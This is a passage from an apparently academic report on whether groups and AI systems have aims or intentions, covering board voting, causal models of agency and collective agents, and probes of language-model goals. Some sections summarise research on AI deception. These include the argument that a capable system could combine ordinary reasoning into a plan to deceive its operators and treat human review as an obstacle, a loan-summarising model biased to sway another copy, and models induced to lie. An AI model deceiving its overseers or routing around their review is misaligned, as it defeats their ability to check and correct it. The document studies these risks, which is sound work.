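The board example shows that a group can have an aim that no member favours, but not that it can have one that no member intends. After the vote, somebody has to make the offer, sign the contract and pay. When Ames signs, she intends that the company buy its rival, even though she thinks it is wasting its money. She acts knowingly, like the politicians who voted for the abortion ban and Lackey's tobacco board.

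An intention-based account can therefore say that the company aims to buy the rival, because Ames and her colleagues intend it to. The example is a problem only for those who think that most members must also *favour* the aim. Even if the board is already committed to buying when the secretary has counted the votes but nobody has read the result, nobody has done anything about the purchase yet, so no behaviour could be directed at it.

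The members probably also share a more general intention to keep the board consistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that if a group stays consistent because each member intends it to, we can explain its rationality without a group mind. The shared intention would explain why the board accepts a conclusion that everyone dislikes. A defender of group agents could answer that we still need the board's judgments to predict what it will do next. But as long as the members know what they are carrying out, we don't need to attribute a separate intention to the board.

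For a group to have an aim that nobody intends, its work has to be divided so that nobody involved knows what the parts add up to. Dividing the work is not enough if someone still sees the whole. The student who works on rockets to pay his mortgage doesn't intend to win the space race, but people in Washington do. Keeping the members' votes secret from one another isn't enough either, since whoever carries out the decision will find out what it was.

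Moen's *Redundant Group Agency* describes a procedure, taken from Franz Dietrich and List, in which one part of a group decides whether $p$ is true and another decides whether $q$ is true if $p$ is. The group then accepts whatever follows from those decisions, even if every member rejects it.

We could reorganise the drug firm along these lines. The marketing department decides whether reports should make doctors think as highly of the medicines as the law allows. It says yes, because it believes the law allows only an accurate impression. The legal department decides whether this policy would give doctors an exaggerated impression. It also says yes, because it knows the law is lax, though it thinks the policy is bad. Together, the two answers commit the firm to giving doctors an exaggerated impression, which both departments think it should not do. A computer program combines the answers,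 designs a suitable report and sends each designer instructions for one part of the page.

If nobody sees both answers or the finished report, no employee intends to mislead doctors. Whoever set up the program intended it to carry out whatever the answers implied, but didn't know that the answers would imply misleading doctors. If the firm is a group agent, List and Pettit could say that it aims to mislead doctors, but Searle would still call the outcome a side effect.

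The firm in versions 1, 2 and 3 is not organised like this. Its judgments, if it has any, are about which format is cheapest or sells best. Neither judgment logically implies that the firm should mislead doctors, so a procedure for keeping its judgments consistent would not commit it to misleading them.

### When members misreport their judgments

All of this assumes that members say what they think. Moen points out that a premise-based procedure gives them a reason not to. If Ames mainly wants to stop the purchase, she can vote that it is illegal even though she believes it is legal. Boyd will vote the same way, so the premise fails and the company doesn't make the purchase.

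Boyd and Cole can do this too. Voting against every premise never hurts a member who cares only about stopping the purchase. If all three do this, the board will record that the purchase is unaffordable, illegal and unprofitable, although for each of these claims, two of the three believe it is false.

Moen's example is a political party that has to decide whether greenhouse gases cause global warming, whether it should support cutting emissions if they do, and whether it should support cutting them. The evidence that they cause warming is overwhelming, and all the members accept it. But two of the three don't want the party to support cuts and vote against the first proposition to make sure that it won't. The party ends up denying something that every member believes. (The two members also reject the second proposition, so Moen must be using "if" in its everyday sense. In elementary logic,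 "if $p$ then $q$" is true whenever $p$ is false, so nobody could consistently reject both.)

An observer who took the intentional stance towards the party would wrongly predict that it believes what the evidence plainly shows, but would understand at once what had happened by looking at the members. Moen concludes that groups are much less predictable as agents than individuals are. On the view of agency that List and Pettit borrow from Dennett, this is a reason to deny that groups are agents.

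His later paper adds that people also control the group's decision by choosing what it votes on. The board will make the purchase if the chair puts the three premises to a vote, but not if she asks only whether to buy. A chair who picks the agenda in order to get the purchase certainly intends it, but the board may instead be following a rule that somebody wrote decades ago. Moen thinks that we should still take the agenda-setter's choice into account, because she could have used her power differently. That may make her partly responsible for the purchase, but she can fail to prevent it without intending it.

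List and Pettit know that members may vote strategically, and one of their remedies is a procedure that gives nobody a reason to lie. A procedure does this if it decides each proposition separately and if extra votes for a proposition can never cause it to fail. Majority voting on each proposition meets both requirements, but it also made the board inconsistent. According to Moen, List and Pettit accept that when the propositions are connected, the only procedures that reliably work are unattractive, such as a dictatorship.

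Their other remedy is to get members to care more about the premises than the conclusion, for instance by creating a culture in which people admire colleagues who vote honestly. Moen objects that this makes group agency depend on an ideal, although List and Pettit say their theory should work for real people, who behave strategically when it suits them. But organisations have less idealistic ways to encourage honesty. If Ames had to sign a statement that the purchase was illegal and defend it to the shareholders, she might hesitate. Requiring a signed statement would work less well for profitability, because it is hard to show that a pessimist was lying.

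A better reply is that treating the party as an agent does explain its denial. The party denies that emissions cause warming because admitting it would put pressure on the party to support policies it doesn't want. We explain people in the same way. Moen himself imagines a woman called Linda who rejects the evidence about warming because she wants to keep consuming as much as she does now. He replies that Linda, unlike the party, does not contain smaller agents with strategies of their own. The two denials do come about differently, but an observer who knows what each wants can predict the party's denial as easily as Linda's.

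The objection weakens claims about what groups believe more than claims about what they want. If everyone on the board votes strategically, we can't trust its recorded opinion that the purchase is illegal, but we can still predict that it won't buy. Strategic voting also makes the original puzzle less common, because members who all oppose a purchase and vote to prevent it won't end up committed to it. How often groups end up with aims that all their members reject therefore depends on how often people vote honestly even when doing so leads to a result they don't want. Moen shows that members often have a reason not to vote honestly, but gives no figures for how often they act on it.

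The drug firm's bonus scheme relies on sales figures rather than votes, but offices could exaggerate their sales just as voters could misreport their opinions. If enough offices exaggerated, the winning format would be the one used by the office that did so most, and the firm would be less reliable at selling medicines than its behaviour had suggested.

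## Causal tests for intention and for collective agents

To find out what the drug firm aims at, we have to ask what it would do if, for example, a clear format sold better than a misleading one. Some AI researchers use causal models to state such questions precisely. A causal model lists the things that matter in a situation and shows which ones affect which others.

```
[Format] ---> (Doctors' beliefs) ---> (Sales) ---> <Payoff>
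    |                                                 ^
    +-------------> (Printing cost) ------------------+
```

In this model of the drug firm, square brackets mark a decision and round brackets mark chance events, which include anything that nobody in the model decides. Angle brackets mark the payoff, which the decision-maker tries to maximize. An arrow means that changing the item at its tail could change the item at its head even if everything else stayed fixed.

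The format can affect the payoff through printing cost or through sales. In version 1 only the printing cost matters, because the firm uses whichever format is cheapest. In versions 2 and 3 only sales matter, because the bonus depends on nothing else.

### Systems that would adapt

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose that an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A policy is a rule for deciding what to do with the information one has.

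They illustrate this with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so a quarter of the time it slips and ends up on the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is

$$0.75\times0.9+0.25\times0.1=0.7.$$

The mouse goes right because its chance of getting the cheese is only 0.3 if it tries to go left. If we put the cheese on the left nine times out of ten and give the mouse enough trials to notice, it will start going left, so it is an agent. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. The stone that behaves as if its goal were to stay where it is also fails the test, since it would not start rolling if rolling became the better option.

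The same kind of experiment can separate ends from means. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, the mouse would stop adapting to how slippery the ice was, so its position mattered only as a way of getting cheese. Kenton and colleagues turn this into a procedure that uses the results of many experiments to draw a diagram with the decisions and payoffs marked. They prove the diagram is correct under five assumptions. Two especially demanding ones are that every agent responds to every change with the best policy available to it, and that the experimenters can make anything in the model depend in any way they like on whatever affects it.

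If hospitals started making their doctors read the appendix, formats would affect beliefs differently, and the offices in version 3 of the drug firm would settle on another format after a few quarters. But if hospital committees fixed every order in advance, beliefs would no longer affect sales, and the offices would stop adapting to how formats affect beliefs. The payoff is therefore sales, and the doctors' beliefs are a means to it. The firm in version 1 is also an agent, since it would switch to a clear format if that became cheaper, but it would not respond to either change at the hospitals.

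It can be hard to see from the diagram that an outcome is a means to the payoff. Kenton and colleagues discuss a proposal to stop a content recommender from manipulating its users' opinions by rewarding it for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of for actual clicks. In the diagram, the users' changed opinions no longer lie on any route to the payoff. But if the user model is built from data on past clicks, a change in how people react to the content will change the predictions and then the recommendations, so the system is still adapting to how it influences people. The drug firm would have the same problem if it tried to reform itself by paying bonuses on *predicted* sales, since predictions based on past sales would still be higher for misleading formats.

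### Guaranteeing the outcome

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, use causal models to ask why an agent chose one policy over another. On their definition, an agent intended to cause an outcome if another policy would have been just as good for the agent had that outcome been guaranteed anyway. Alice waters her plants, and they grow. If they were certain to grow without her, she would have no reason to water them, so she intends to make them grow. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car as well. He would not start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, so he intends to get the money. But he would still start it if the car were going to burn anyway, so destroying the car is a side effect.

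Suppose the drug firm gets a payoff of 100 from the misleading format and 80 from a clear one. To apply the definition, we imagine that doctors would have the same false belief even if the firm used the clear format.

| Source of the gap | Misleading format | Clear format | Clear format, false belief guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misled doctors prescribe more | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| The misleading format is cheaper to print | 100 | 80 | 80 |

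If the gap exists only because doctors are misled, the guarantee makes the clear format just as good, so misleading them was the reason for choosing the misleading format. If the gap comes from printing costs, the clear format stays at 80, and misleading doctors was a side effect.

In symbols, let $\pi$ be the policy the agent chose, $\hat\pi$ an alternative, $U$ the payoff and $Y$ the outcome in question. The main condition is

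$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U]\le\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[U_{Y_\pi}].$$

The left side is the expected payoff of the chosen policy. The right side is the expected payoff of the alternative if $Y$ were fixed at the value it would have under the chosen policy. For the drug firm, the inequality is $100\le100$ in the upper row, which is true, and $100\le80$ in the lower row, which is false.

An agent may also have several reasons, none of which is enough by itself. Suppose that 12 of the 20 points come from misled doctors and 8 from cheaper printing. Guaranteeing the false belief raises the clear format only to 92, and guaranteeing the saving raises it only to 88, but guaranteeing both raises it to 100. Ward and colleagues therefore allow an outcome to be intended as part of a set, provided that no smaller part of the set would be enough. This condition excludes side effects. If the misleading front page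 also won a design prize that brought in no money, we could drop the prize from the set and still reach 100.

They add a similar condition about circumstances, so that an agent doesn't intend an outcome that would have happened whatever the agent did. For example, some doctors may overrate the medicines without ever opening the reports. The firm did not intend these doctors' false belief, even if it profits from it.

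The payoff has to be what the choice of format depends on. In version 1 that is the saving on printing, because the firm would switch to a cheaper clear format even if it lost more in sales than it saved. If we entered the firm's total earnings instead, misleading doctors might count as one of its reasons, since misled doctors presumably prescribe more.

This definition counts necessary means as intended, along with ends. A robot that fetches coffee also intends to get the beans and work the machine. So misleading doctors could still be one of the drug firm's aims, as a means to sales, even if the firm wouldn't react to doctors who learned the truth but kept prescribing. Similarly, Bob can intend his garage to burn as a means to an insurance payout, though he wouldn't care whether it burned if the company paid him either way. Still, nothing at the firm keeps track of what doctors believe.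 Whether this matters depends on whose view of the world the causal model describes.

### Whose policy it is

Ward and colleagues give two versions of their definition. In the subjective version, the model describes what the agent believes. They illustrate it with a well-known case in which Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, loses control of the car out of nervousness and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis did not intend to kill his uncle by running over the pedestrian, because he did not know the pedestrian was his uncle.

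The designer who copies the winning format is in a similar position. She believes that the format sells, but she has no beliefs about how it affects what doctors believe. On the subjective version, she doesn't intend to mislead them, although an outsider can see that the format would not have won the bonus without misleading them. The managers who pay the bonus don't intend it either, since they think of the scheme as a way to reward sales.

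The behavioural version uses a model of the world as it is, and we don't need to know the agent's beliefs or payoffs. We guarantee the outcome and see whether the agent changes its policy. We can apply this version to the offices and the bonus scheme together, which have no beliefs unless the firm is a group agent.

If guaranteeing the false belief puts both formats at 100, the firm has no reason to give up the misleading one, and an observer might see no change. Ward and colleagues prove that the two versions agree if the agent responds to every change with the best policy and departs from the alternative only when doing so brings *strictly* more. The bonus scheme doesn't meet the second condition, because the choice between formats that sell equally well is left to chance. We can break the tie by giving the clear format a small advantage, worth 1. If misled doctors were the source of the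 gap, the clear format would then score 81 without the guarantee and 101 with it, so the firm would switch. If printing cost were the source, the clear format would score 81 either way and the firm would not switch.

Whether a system is an agent also depends on what we count as its policy. The layout of the reports changes when doctors change, but the rule "copy whatever sold most" does not. Kenton and colleagues discuss a thermostat connected to a heater that someone has altered so that it cools the room. The thermostat still turns the heater on when the room is cold, so it is not an agent by itself. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the heater, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues make the same distinction for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. The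 training process adapts to a different environment, but the finished program generally does not.

The bonus scheme is like the thermostat. If a new tax made every extra sale lose money, the scheme would go on rewarding sales until a manager changed it. A designer who lays out whatever page she receives doesn't adapt to the doctors. The larger system adapts to them as offices try formats, the scheme rewards one format and the other offices copy it. If misleading doctors is anyone's policy, it is that system's. This view is close to the function-based account, since the system adapts by keeping some formats and dropping others.

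### When several agents count as one

That system contains many people with their own aims, but the diagram gives it a single decision. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, ask when it is right to model a group this way. Their main concern is that several simple AI systems might inadvertently form a collective agent with goals that none of them has. On their account, a group is a collective agent if we can correctly predict its behaviour by treating its joint actions as the rational pursuit of one objective.

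The modeller starts with a detailed model, in which each member makes its own decisions, and a simple model, in which one decision-maker replaces the members, and then specifies how to translate between the two. For example, ten offices' formats might become "the firm's format", and a change in how each office's doctors read reports might become a change in how doctors in general read them.

Suppose we make a change in the detailed model, let the members respond and translate the result into the terms of the simple model. We should get the same answer if we translate the change first and let the single decision-maker respond to it. If $\tilde y$ is the change, $\omega$ translates changes and $\tau$ translates outcomes, the requirement is

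$$P_{\text{members}}\big(\tau(V)\mid\tilde y\big)=P_{\text{group}}\big(V^*\mid\omega(\tilde y)\big),$$

where $V$ stands for the outcomes in the detailed model and $V^*$ for those in the simple one. The equation has to hold for every change that the translation covers, and also when there is no change. The simple model is then an *abstraction* of the detailed one. It is a *strong* abstraction if every change one could make in the simple model also corresponds to some change in the detailed model.

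The single decision-maker must also be rational by some standard. Jørgensen and colleagues mostly require it to choose whatever has the highest expected payoff, given everything else in the model. No general formula gives the group's payoff in terms of its members' payoffs. Instead, the modeller proposes an objective and checks whether the single decision-maker's choices would maximise it in every circumstance, a test that more than one objective may pass.

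Any group can count as an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes, because for such an agent any action is as good as any other. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore define a non-trivial agent as one whose behaviour differs between at least two circumstances. This excludes a rock, but not a group that changes its behaviour for no reason, since an indifferent agent might do that too. Attributing an objective to a group is informative only if the objective rules out some of the things the group might have done.

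### Actors and critics

Their main example is a common two-part design for learning systems. The critic predicts how much reward each action would bring, and its payoff depends only on how accurate those predictions are. The actor chooses an action, and its payoff is the critic's prediction for that action, so neither part's payoff is the reward itself.

Suppose action A leads to a good state with probability 0.2 and action B with probability 0.7. The system gets a reward with probability 0.9 in the good state and 0.1 otherwise. The expected rewards are

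$$A:\ 0.2\times0.9+0.8\times0.1=0.26,\qquad B:\ 0.7\times0.9+0.3\times0.1=0.66.$$

An accurate critic outputs these numbers, and the actor chooses B. If we swapped the two actions' chances of reaching the good state, the critic would swap its predictions and the actor would choose A. A single agent that wanted the reward would also choose B in the first case and A in the second.

Kenton and colleagues had suggested modeling the pair as a single agent. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this model is a strong abstraction and that the single agent's objective is the reward. This explains how the system can plainly try to influence the state it ends up in, even though a diagram that leaves out the actor as a decision-maker seems to imply that it has no incentive to do so.

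The proof covers changes to the actions, the states and the rewards, but not to the critic. If somebody tampered with the critic's predictions, the actor would still follow them, and treating the pair as an agent that wants the reward would lead us to mispredict its behavior. Offices that exaggerated their sales would affect the drug firm in a similar way.

The example shows how a whole can pursue something that neither part has as its objective. It gives less support to the claim that a goal can exist without being represented anywhere, because the critic is designed to predict the reward.

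### Shared aims and voting

Members who share an objective do not always form a collective agent. Jørgensen and colleagues describe two agents who both get the payoffs in this table. We can imagine the agents as the drug firm's design and data departments. Both would prefer clear reports, but a half-changed report is useless.

| | Data: old style | Data: clear style |
|---|---|---|
| Design: old style | 1 | 0 |
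| Design: clear style | 0 | 2 |

If both departments use the old style, neither can gain by switching alone, so they may never switch. A single agent with the same payoffs would choose the clear style for both. If we treat the departments as one agent, we will therefore predict that the reports will become clear, and we may be wrong. If each department instead assumed that the other would respond in the best way, both would switch, and they would count as a collective agent.

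The procedure in *Discovering Agents* would treat the two departments as one agent simply because they have the same payoff. Kenton and colleagues report this as an error. The procedure also treats a human and a robot assistant that share a payoff as one agent, although only the human knows what she prefers.

To test whether groups with conflicting preferences can behave as one agent, Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country decides how much to pollute. Citizens gain from their own country's pollution up to a point and lose from the world's total. The researchers changed how much individual citizens gain, as a tax or a campaign might, and let the countries settle at pollution levels where nobody could do better by voting differently.

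They then modelled each country as a single agent whose payoff has the same form as a citizen's. They trained a neural network on 1,000 simulated changes to learn how changes in citizens' preferences should alter the countries' preferences, and tested it on 500 more. The table gives the average error in predicted pollution, summed over the five countries. The baseline always predicts the pollution level that would have occurred without any change.

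| Voting rule | Error, countries as agents | Error, baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Payments for honest reports | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 |

Under the payments rule (the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism), money transfers give citizens a reason to report their preferences honestly, and the country chooses the level with the highest total payoff. The sum of the citizens' payoffs has the same form as each citizen's payoff, so the country really is a single agent in this model, and the small error comes from the fitting. There was no such guarantee for the median vote, but its error was also small, 88.6 per cent below the baseline.

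When a randomly chosen citizen decides for each country, treating countries as agents is slightly worse than the baseline. But once we know who the dictator is, we can predict the country well by treating it as an agent with that citizen's preferences. The country has no objective that stays the same from one draw to the next. Jørgensen and colleagues present the simulation as a proof of concept and chose simplicity over realism, so it provides little evidence about how far actual countries behave as agents.

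### Ruling out a collective agent

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that a group cannot be a non-trivial agent if no member's policy would change in response to a change anywhere else in the model. In that case, the group's policy cannot change either. The proof assumes that the simple model is a strong abstraction and that its account of what the group observes does not merge situations that the detailed model distinguishes.

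Lumping can make an agent's preferences appear to change when its rule has not. For example, an office might always send a short report in winter and a long one in summer. If the simple model doesn't record the season and we make winters more common, the office will appear to prefer short reports more strongly than before.

If the drug firm's offices never changed their formats, we could therefore conclude that no collective agent chose them, however much the formats misled doctors. But the theorem doesn't imply that members who adapt will form a collective agent, and the two departments that want clear reports show that they may not. In versions 2 and 3 the offices do adapt, so the theorem doesn't apply and we have to check the predictions.

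As we saw when inferring goals from behaviour, we can predict the firm's behaviour better by assuming that it aims for sales than by assuming that it aims to mislead doctors. The predictions won't be exact, because an office may win by luck and the offices may never try the best format. If the offices together count as a collective agent, its objective is sales, and misleading doctors is at most a means to that.

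Ten separate companies that each copied their best-selling competitor would pass the same test, because they would arrive at the same formats. Jørgensen and colleagues would probably accept this, since they mention that we might ascribe collective agency to a market of buyers and sellers. But it means passing the test cannot show that there is an organisation to hold responsible.

### What the tests depend on

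The results depend on what we include in the model. Kenton and colleagues point out that if we leave out the real payoff, their procedure labels whatever leads to it as the payoff. If we omitted sales from a model of the drug firm, we would therefore conclude that the firm misleads doctors as an end in itself. A regulator who had never heard of the bonus scheme would be in roughly this position. If we omitted doctors' beliefs, we could not ask whether the firm intended to mislead them. If we included the light that reaches a doctor's eyes from the page, causing that pattern of light would also count as intended, since it is a necessary step towards misleading her.

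Similarly, if we leave a decision out of the model, the procedure labels the effects of that decision as decisions. For example, if the model omits the operator who controls the puppet by radio, the puppet's movements look like its own choices. If we include the operator, we can change the effects of the puppet's movements without the operator knowing, and the puppet will not adapt. In this respect causal tests improve on simply watching behaviour, but only if someone has thought to look for an operator.

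We also need to know what would happen in circumstances that may never arise. Nobody can guarantee that every doctor believes the medicines work better than they do, to see whether the drug firm then changes its format. But an investigator might find a region where a newspaper article had already convinced doctors of this, and check whether clear reports led to as many sales there as misleading ones. If the region was otherwise like the rest, the result would help fill in the table of payoffs.

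Even an easy experiment may change more than one thing. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When they added that the user already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Taken literally, the behavioural test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, because it changed its behaviour once that outcome was guaranteed. But the added sentence also identified the instructions as being for C-4, which GPT-4 may not have recognised before. Or the mention of C-4 may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm.

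The causal account of collective agents is also limited because it describes members who have already settled on policies that fit one another. Jørgensen and colleagues note that it doesn't naturally cover the learning that leads to those policies, or strategies that cycle. It can therefore compare the drug firm before the ban in version 3 with the firm after it has settled on a new format, but it can't describe the quarters of trial and error in between.

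These tests still have to assume that agents choose what serves their ends, because an agent that had the opposite ends and always chose what served them worst would adapt in exactly the same way.

The tests of agency in *Discovering Agents* and *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* are therefore behaviour-based, although they use a wider range of behaviour than anyone could observe. The behavioural version of Ward and colleagues' definition of intention is also behaviour-based. In this report's terms, it identifies goals, including those that are only means to an end. Their subjective version is closer to an intention-based account because it depends on what the agent believes, but it concerns the agent's reasons for choosing a policy, which Ward and colleagues distinguish from intention as a mental state.

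The two versions of the definition can therefore give different results for the drug firm. Under the behavioural version, the offices and the bonus scheme together intended to mislead doctors in versions 2 and 3 of the case. Under the subjective version, no employee intended this, and neither did the firm, unless we can find a picture of the world that belongs to the firm and includes the doctors' beliefs.

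## Goals in a single AI system and in its parts

Researchers can record every number an AI model computes, which brings them closer to checking how it represents the world. Nobody can inspect a drug firm this way to see whether it represents doctors' beliefs. A model also has parts and reasons in steps, so we can ask, as we did about the firm, whether the whole can aim at an outcome that none of its parts represents.

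Suppose the drug firm closes its regional offices and has a language model write the reports. The model finds the past reports that led to the most sales, lists what they have in common, and writes a new report with the same features. Those past reports misled doctors, so the new one does too, although none of these steps refers to what doctors believe.

Smith and colleagues discuss a real system in which one copy of a model summarises loan applications and a second copy reads the summaries and decides who gets a loan. The system was deliberately rewarded in training for favouring certain nationalities, and the first copy came to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically. The first copy may have been planning to influence the second, or it may just have acquired a reflex to be harsher about some nationalities. Smith and colleagues guess that it was a reflex, because the training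 was so narrow, but they think only further investigation could settle the question.

### Patterns that no part represents

In chess, a discovered attack moves one piece out of the way so that a piece behind it attacks something. A program that chooses moves by searching possible continuations may make discovered attacks so often that an opponent can plan around them. But the program need not contain anything that represents discovered attacks, since each one may just have been the best move found in that search. Smith and colleagues use this example to show that a regular pattern in behaviour need not have a common cause inside the system.

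Smith and colleagues also imagine a model that is just an enormous table, with a stored reply for every possible question. Some of the replies might look like strategic lies, but the table would store them in the same way as the honest ones. Nobody could build a table that large, and they don't think language models work much like the chess program either. The examples show only that such patterns are possible.

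The chess program scores positions by how good they are for winning, and discovered attacks are a means to winning. Similarly, the model that writes the drug firm's reports keeps track of sales, and misleading doctors is a means to sales. Both systems use a *means* that none of their parts represents. These examples don't show that a system could have an ultimate goal that nothing inside it keeps track of.

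### Deep deceptiveness

So8res (2023), in *Deep Deceptiveness*, argues that an AI system could come to deceive people although none of its ways of thinking is deceptive. (So8res is the username of Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher.) The argument concerns a system whose developers have trained it not to have deceptive thoughts, and it goes roughly like this:

1. The system has an objective that it would achieve better if its operators believed something false. This is a fact about the world and not about any part of the system.
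2. The system is good at general reasoning, such as noticing obstacles and looking for patterns. Its developers can't train this away without making it useless.
3. General reasoning tends to find whatever would serve the objective.
4. So, as the system becomes more capable, its ordinary ways of thinking are likely to combine at some point into a plan that works by deceiving the operators.

Soares illustrates this with a story about a system that designs laboratory experiments and treats the delays caused by human review as one more obstacle. He says the story's details are unlikely, but argues that this is no reason to dismiss it, because a capable system's thoughts must be organised *somehow*, and any set of tools general enough to solve hard problems can also combine in ways its developers did not want.

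By the end of the story, the system has a description of its operators and how carefully they check its work, so this isn't quite a case in which no part represents the outcome. The system represents people checking less, but nothing in it classifies this as deception. The drug firm's report-writing model is a better example because it has no description of the doctors.

One objection is that the argument leaves out any competing aim. A system that also wanted to be honest could use its general reasoning to spot plans that would mislead people and avoid them. Nor would one aim necessarily drive out the other. Suppose a system puts a share $a$ of its effort into its experiments and the rest into being honest, and tries to make

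$$\log a+\log(1-a)$$

as large as possible. The best choice is $a=\tfrac12$, and the value falls without limit as either share approaches zero, so the system would never give up either aim.

A defender of the argument can reply that it is easier to train a system towards a concrete goal than towards honesty, which covers many kinds of behaviour and is hard to define. Training might therefore produce a reflex against obvious lies rather than a desire to be honest, and the system might come to treat that reflex as an obstacle. This could happen, but the argument doesn't show that it would, because the outcome depends on what training produces and the post reports no experiments.

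Another objection is that developers could train a system to report its reasoning faithfully instead of just penalising deception. Soares answers that some researchers at major laboratories seemed to him to be relying on penalties. He also thinks faithful reporting would face a similar difficulty, because a system may understand its own reasoning and still not care about reporting it.

A scruple about an act can fail to apply when the same harm is described more abstractly. Soares points out that people who would refuse to stab a hundred civilians may still be willing to drop a bomb that kills tens of thousands. So although people are generally intelligent too, and many of them don't deceive others even when they would gain from it, this might not show that good behaviour can survive an increase in intelligence.

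He sees two ways to solve the problem. Developers could understand a system well enough to ensure its thoughts never combine in this way, or they could build it so that deceiving people would not serve its objectives. At the drug firm, the second solution would mean basing the bonus on how well doctors understood the trials. This would work for both the offices and the report-writing model, and nobody would have to find the step where the deception happens.

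### Inferring a goal from performance

Researchers have two main ways to find out whether a real model has a goal. They can see how well it performs or look for the goal in its internal states.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, describe a behavioural measure by MacDermott and colleagues (2024). It scores how goal-directed a system is towards something by how well we can predict its choices if we suppose it is trying to get as much of that thing as possible. A mouse that wanders through a maze at random gets the lowest score for pursuing cheese, and one that always makes the single best move towards the cheese gets the highest.

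A mouse might also score badly because it has a poor sense of smell. Everitt and colleagues (2025) try to separate ability from effort in language models. They use controlled tests to estimate a model's abilities, work out how well it could do on a larger task with those abilities, and compare this with how well it actually does. Suppose a task has two stages, and a model completes each 90 per cent of the time when given that stage alone. It should complete the whole task about $0.9\times0.9=81$ per cent of the time. If it manages only 50 per cent, it isn't making full use of its abilities, unless it also has difficulty combining the stages.

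Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, report that the measure by Everitt and colleagues gives different results from performance alone and generalises across tasks. Their own study combines behavioural tests with an examination of the model's internals. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, a text map of a square grid with walls and asked it to move to a goal square one step at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, with six wall densities. For each combination of size and density, they made ten grids and ran the model ten times on each, for a total of 3,000 runs.

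The model made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls. But when Arghal and colleagues rotated or reflected a grid, or swapped the start and the goal, they found no statistically significant difference in its performance. This suggests that the model was heading for the goal square rather than following a habit such as going right and then down.

They then added a key to some of the grids.

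| Grid | Reached the goal | Picked up the key |
|---|---|---|
| Key needed to open a door | 100% | 100% |
| Key but no door | 98.9% | 17.0% |
| Two equally short routes, key on one | 71.4% | 67.3% |
| The same two routes, no key | 75.5% | – |

The model used the key without difficulty when it needed one. But it also sometimes picked up a key that was no use, and on the grids with a key but no door, 75 per cent of its wrong moves took it closer to the key. On the grids with two routes, it usually took the one with the key. (The difference in success between the last two rows is small enough to be chance, since there were only about a hundred pairs of runs.)

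One could say that the model had a second goal of collecting keys, which nobody had given it. Or it might have wanted only to reach the goal square and believed that a key would probably be useful, as keys are in most games. The two explanations attribute different desires and beliefs to the model, but they predict much the same moves.

### Looking for a goal inside

To find out what a model represents, researchers often train a small program, called a probe, to predict something from the numbers the model computes internally. If the probe can predict where the goal square is on grids it was not trained on, those numbers must contain information about the square's location.

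Xu and Rivera (2024) made an early attempt to detect goal-directedness from a model's internal activity. According to Rajcic and Søgaard, they trained some models with sparse feedback and others with dense feedback, on the view that sparse feedback makes a model more goal-directed. They then trained classifiers to tell the two groups apart from their internal activity. But even a perfect classifier would show only how a model had been trained, and we would still need a reason to think that the training had given it a goal.

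Arghal and colleagues probed the model from their grid experiments and found that it represented a coarse map of the grid, with the approximate positions of itself and the goal, and plans several moves long. Its moves were broadly consistent with the map. After the model had reasoned in words about its next move, its internal states contained more information about that move and less about the layout and the longer plan.

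The map helps us interpret the model's mistakes. If it places the goal one column too far to the left, a move that is wrong on the real grid may be right on the map, and we can't infer from the mistake how hard the model was trying. But a model can represent a place without trying to get there, just as a driver can know where the police station is without driving to it. To show that a representation works as a goal, researchers would have to change it and see whether the model went somewhere else.

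Thormann describes an experiment of this kind in which Yang and colleagues (2024) told language models either to answer honestly or to lie about true and false statements. Each of the four combinations of instruction and statement produced a recognisable pattern of internal activity. When the researchers replaced the patterns from lying with patterns from honest answers, the models answered honestly, so the replaced patterns had helped to cause the lies. Zhu and colleagues found that they could use a probe of a model's internal activity to identify what a character in a story believed. Language models may therefore have a representation of what somebody else believes, which the drug firm lacks. Thormann thinks nobody has yet shown that models *use* such representations to choose what to say when they mislead someone.

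A system may have a goal even if researchers can't find a representation of it. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a mouse can reach a goal without representing it explicitly, citing a study in which El-Gaby and colleagues found that cells in mouse brains track the animal's progress through a task. If so, a researcher who searched a mouse's brain for a representation of cheese might find none, even though the mouse was obviously after the cheese. Cells in its brain would still track its progress, much as the drug firm's bonus scheme tracks sales.

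Rajcic and Søgaard also tried to detect goals. They trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and used probes to predict from the networks' raw weights which task each had learned. The probes did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goals are not directly encoded, because networks can carry out the same task in many different ways.

This seems too strong. The weights determine what a network does, so anyone who has them could run the network on examples of both tasks and see which it does better. If it does better on one, the information was in the weights and the probes failed to extract it. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the kind of probe they used may be partly responsible. Their probes also had to find something common to hundreds of separately trained networks, whereas Arghal and colleagues studied only one model. It is also not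 obvious that sorting points into two groups is a goal at all.

### Whether the measurements are objective

Rajcic and Søgaard mainly argue that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. They think a goal-directedness score measures only how well some formal model fits a system, not whether the system has a goal.

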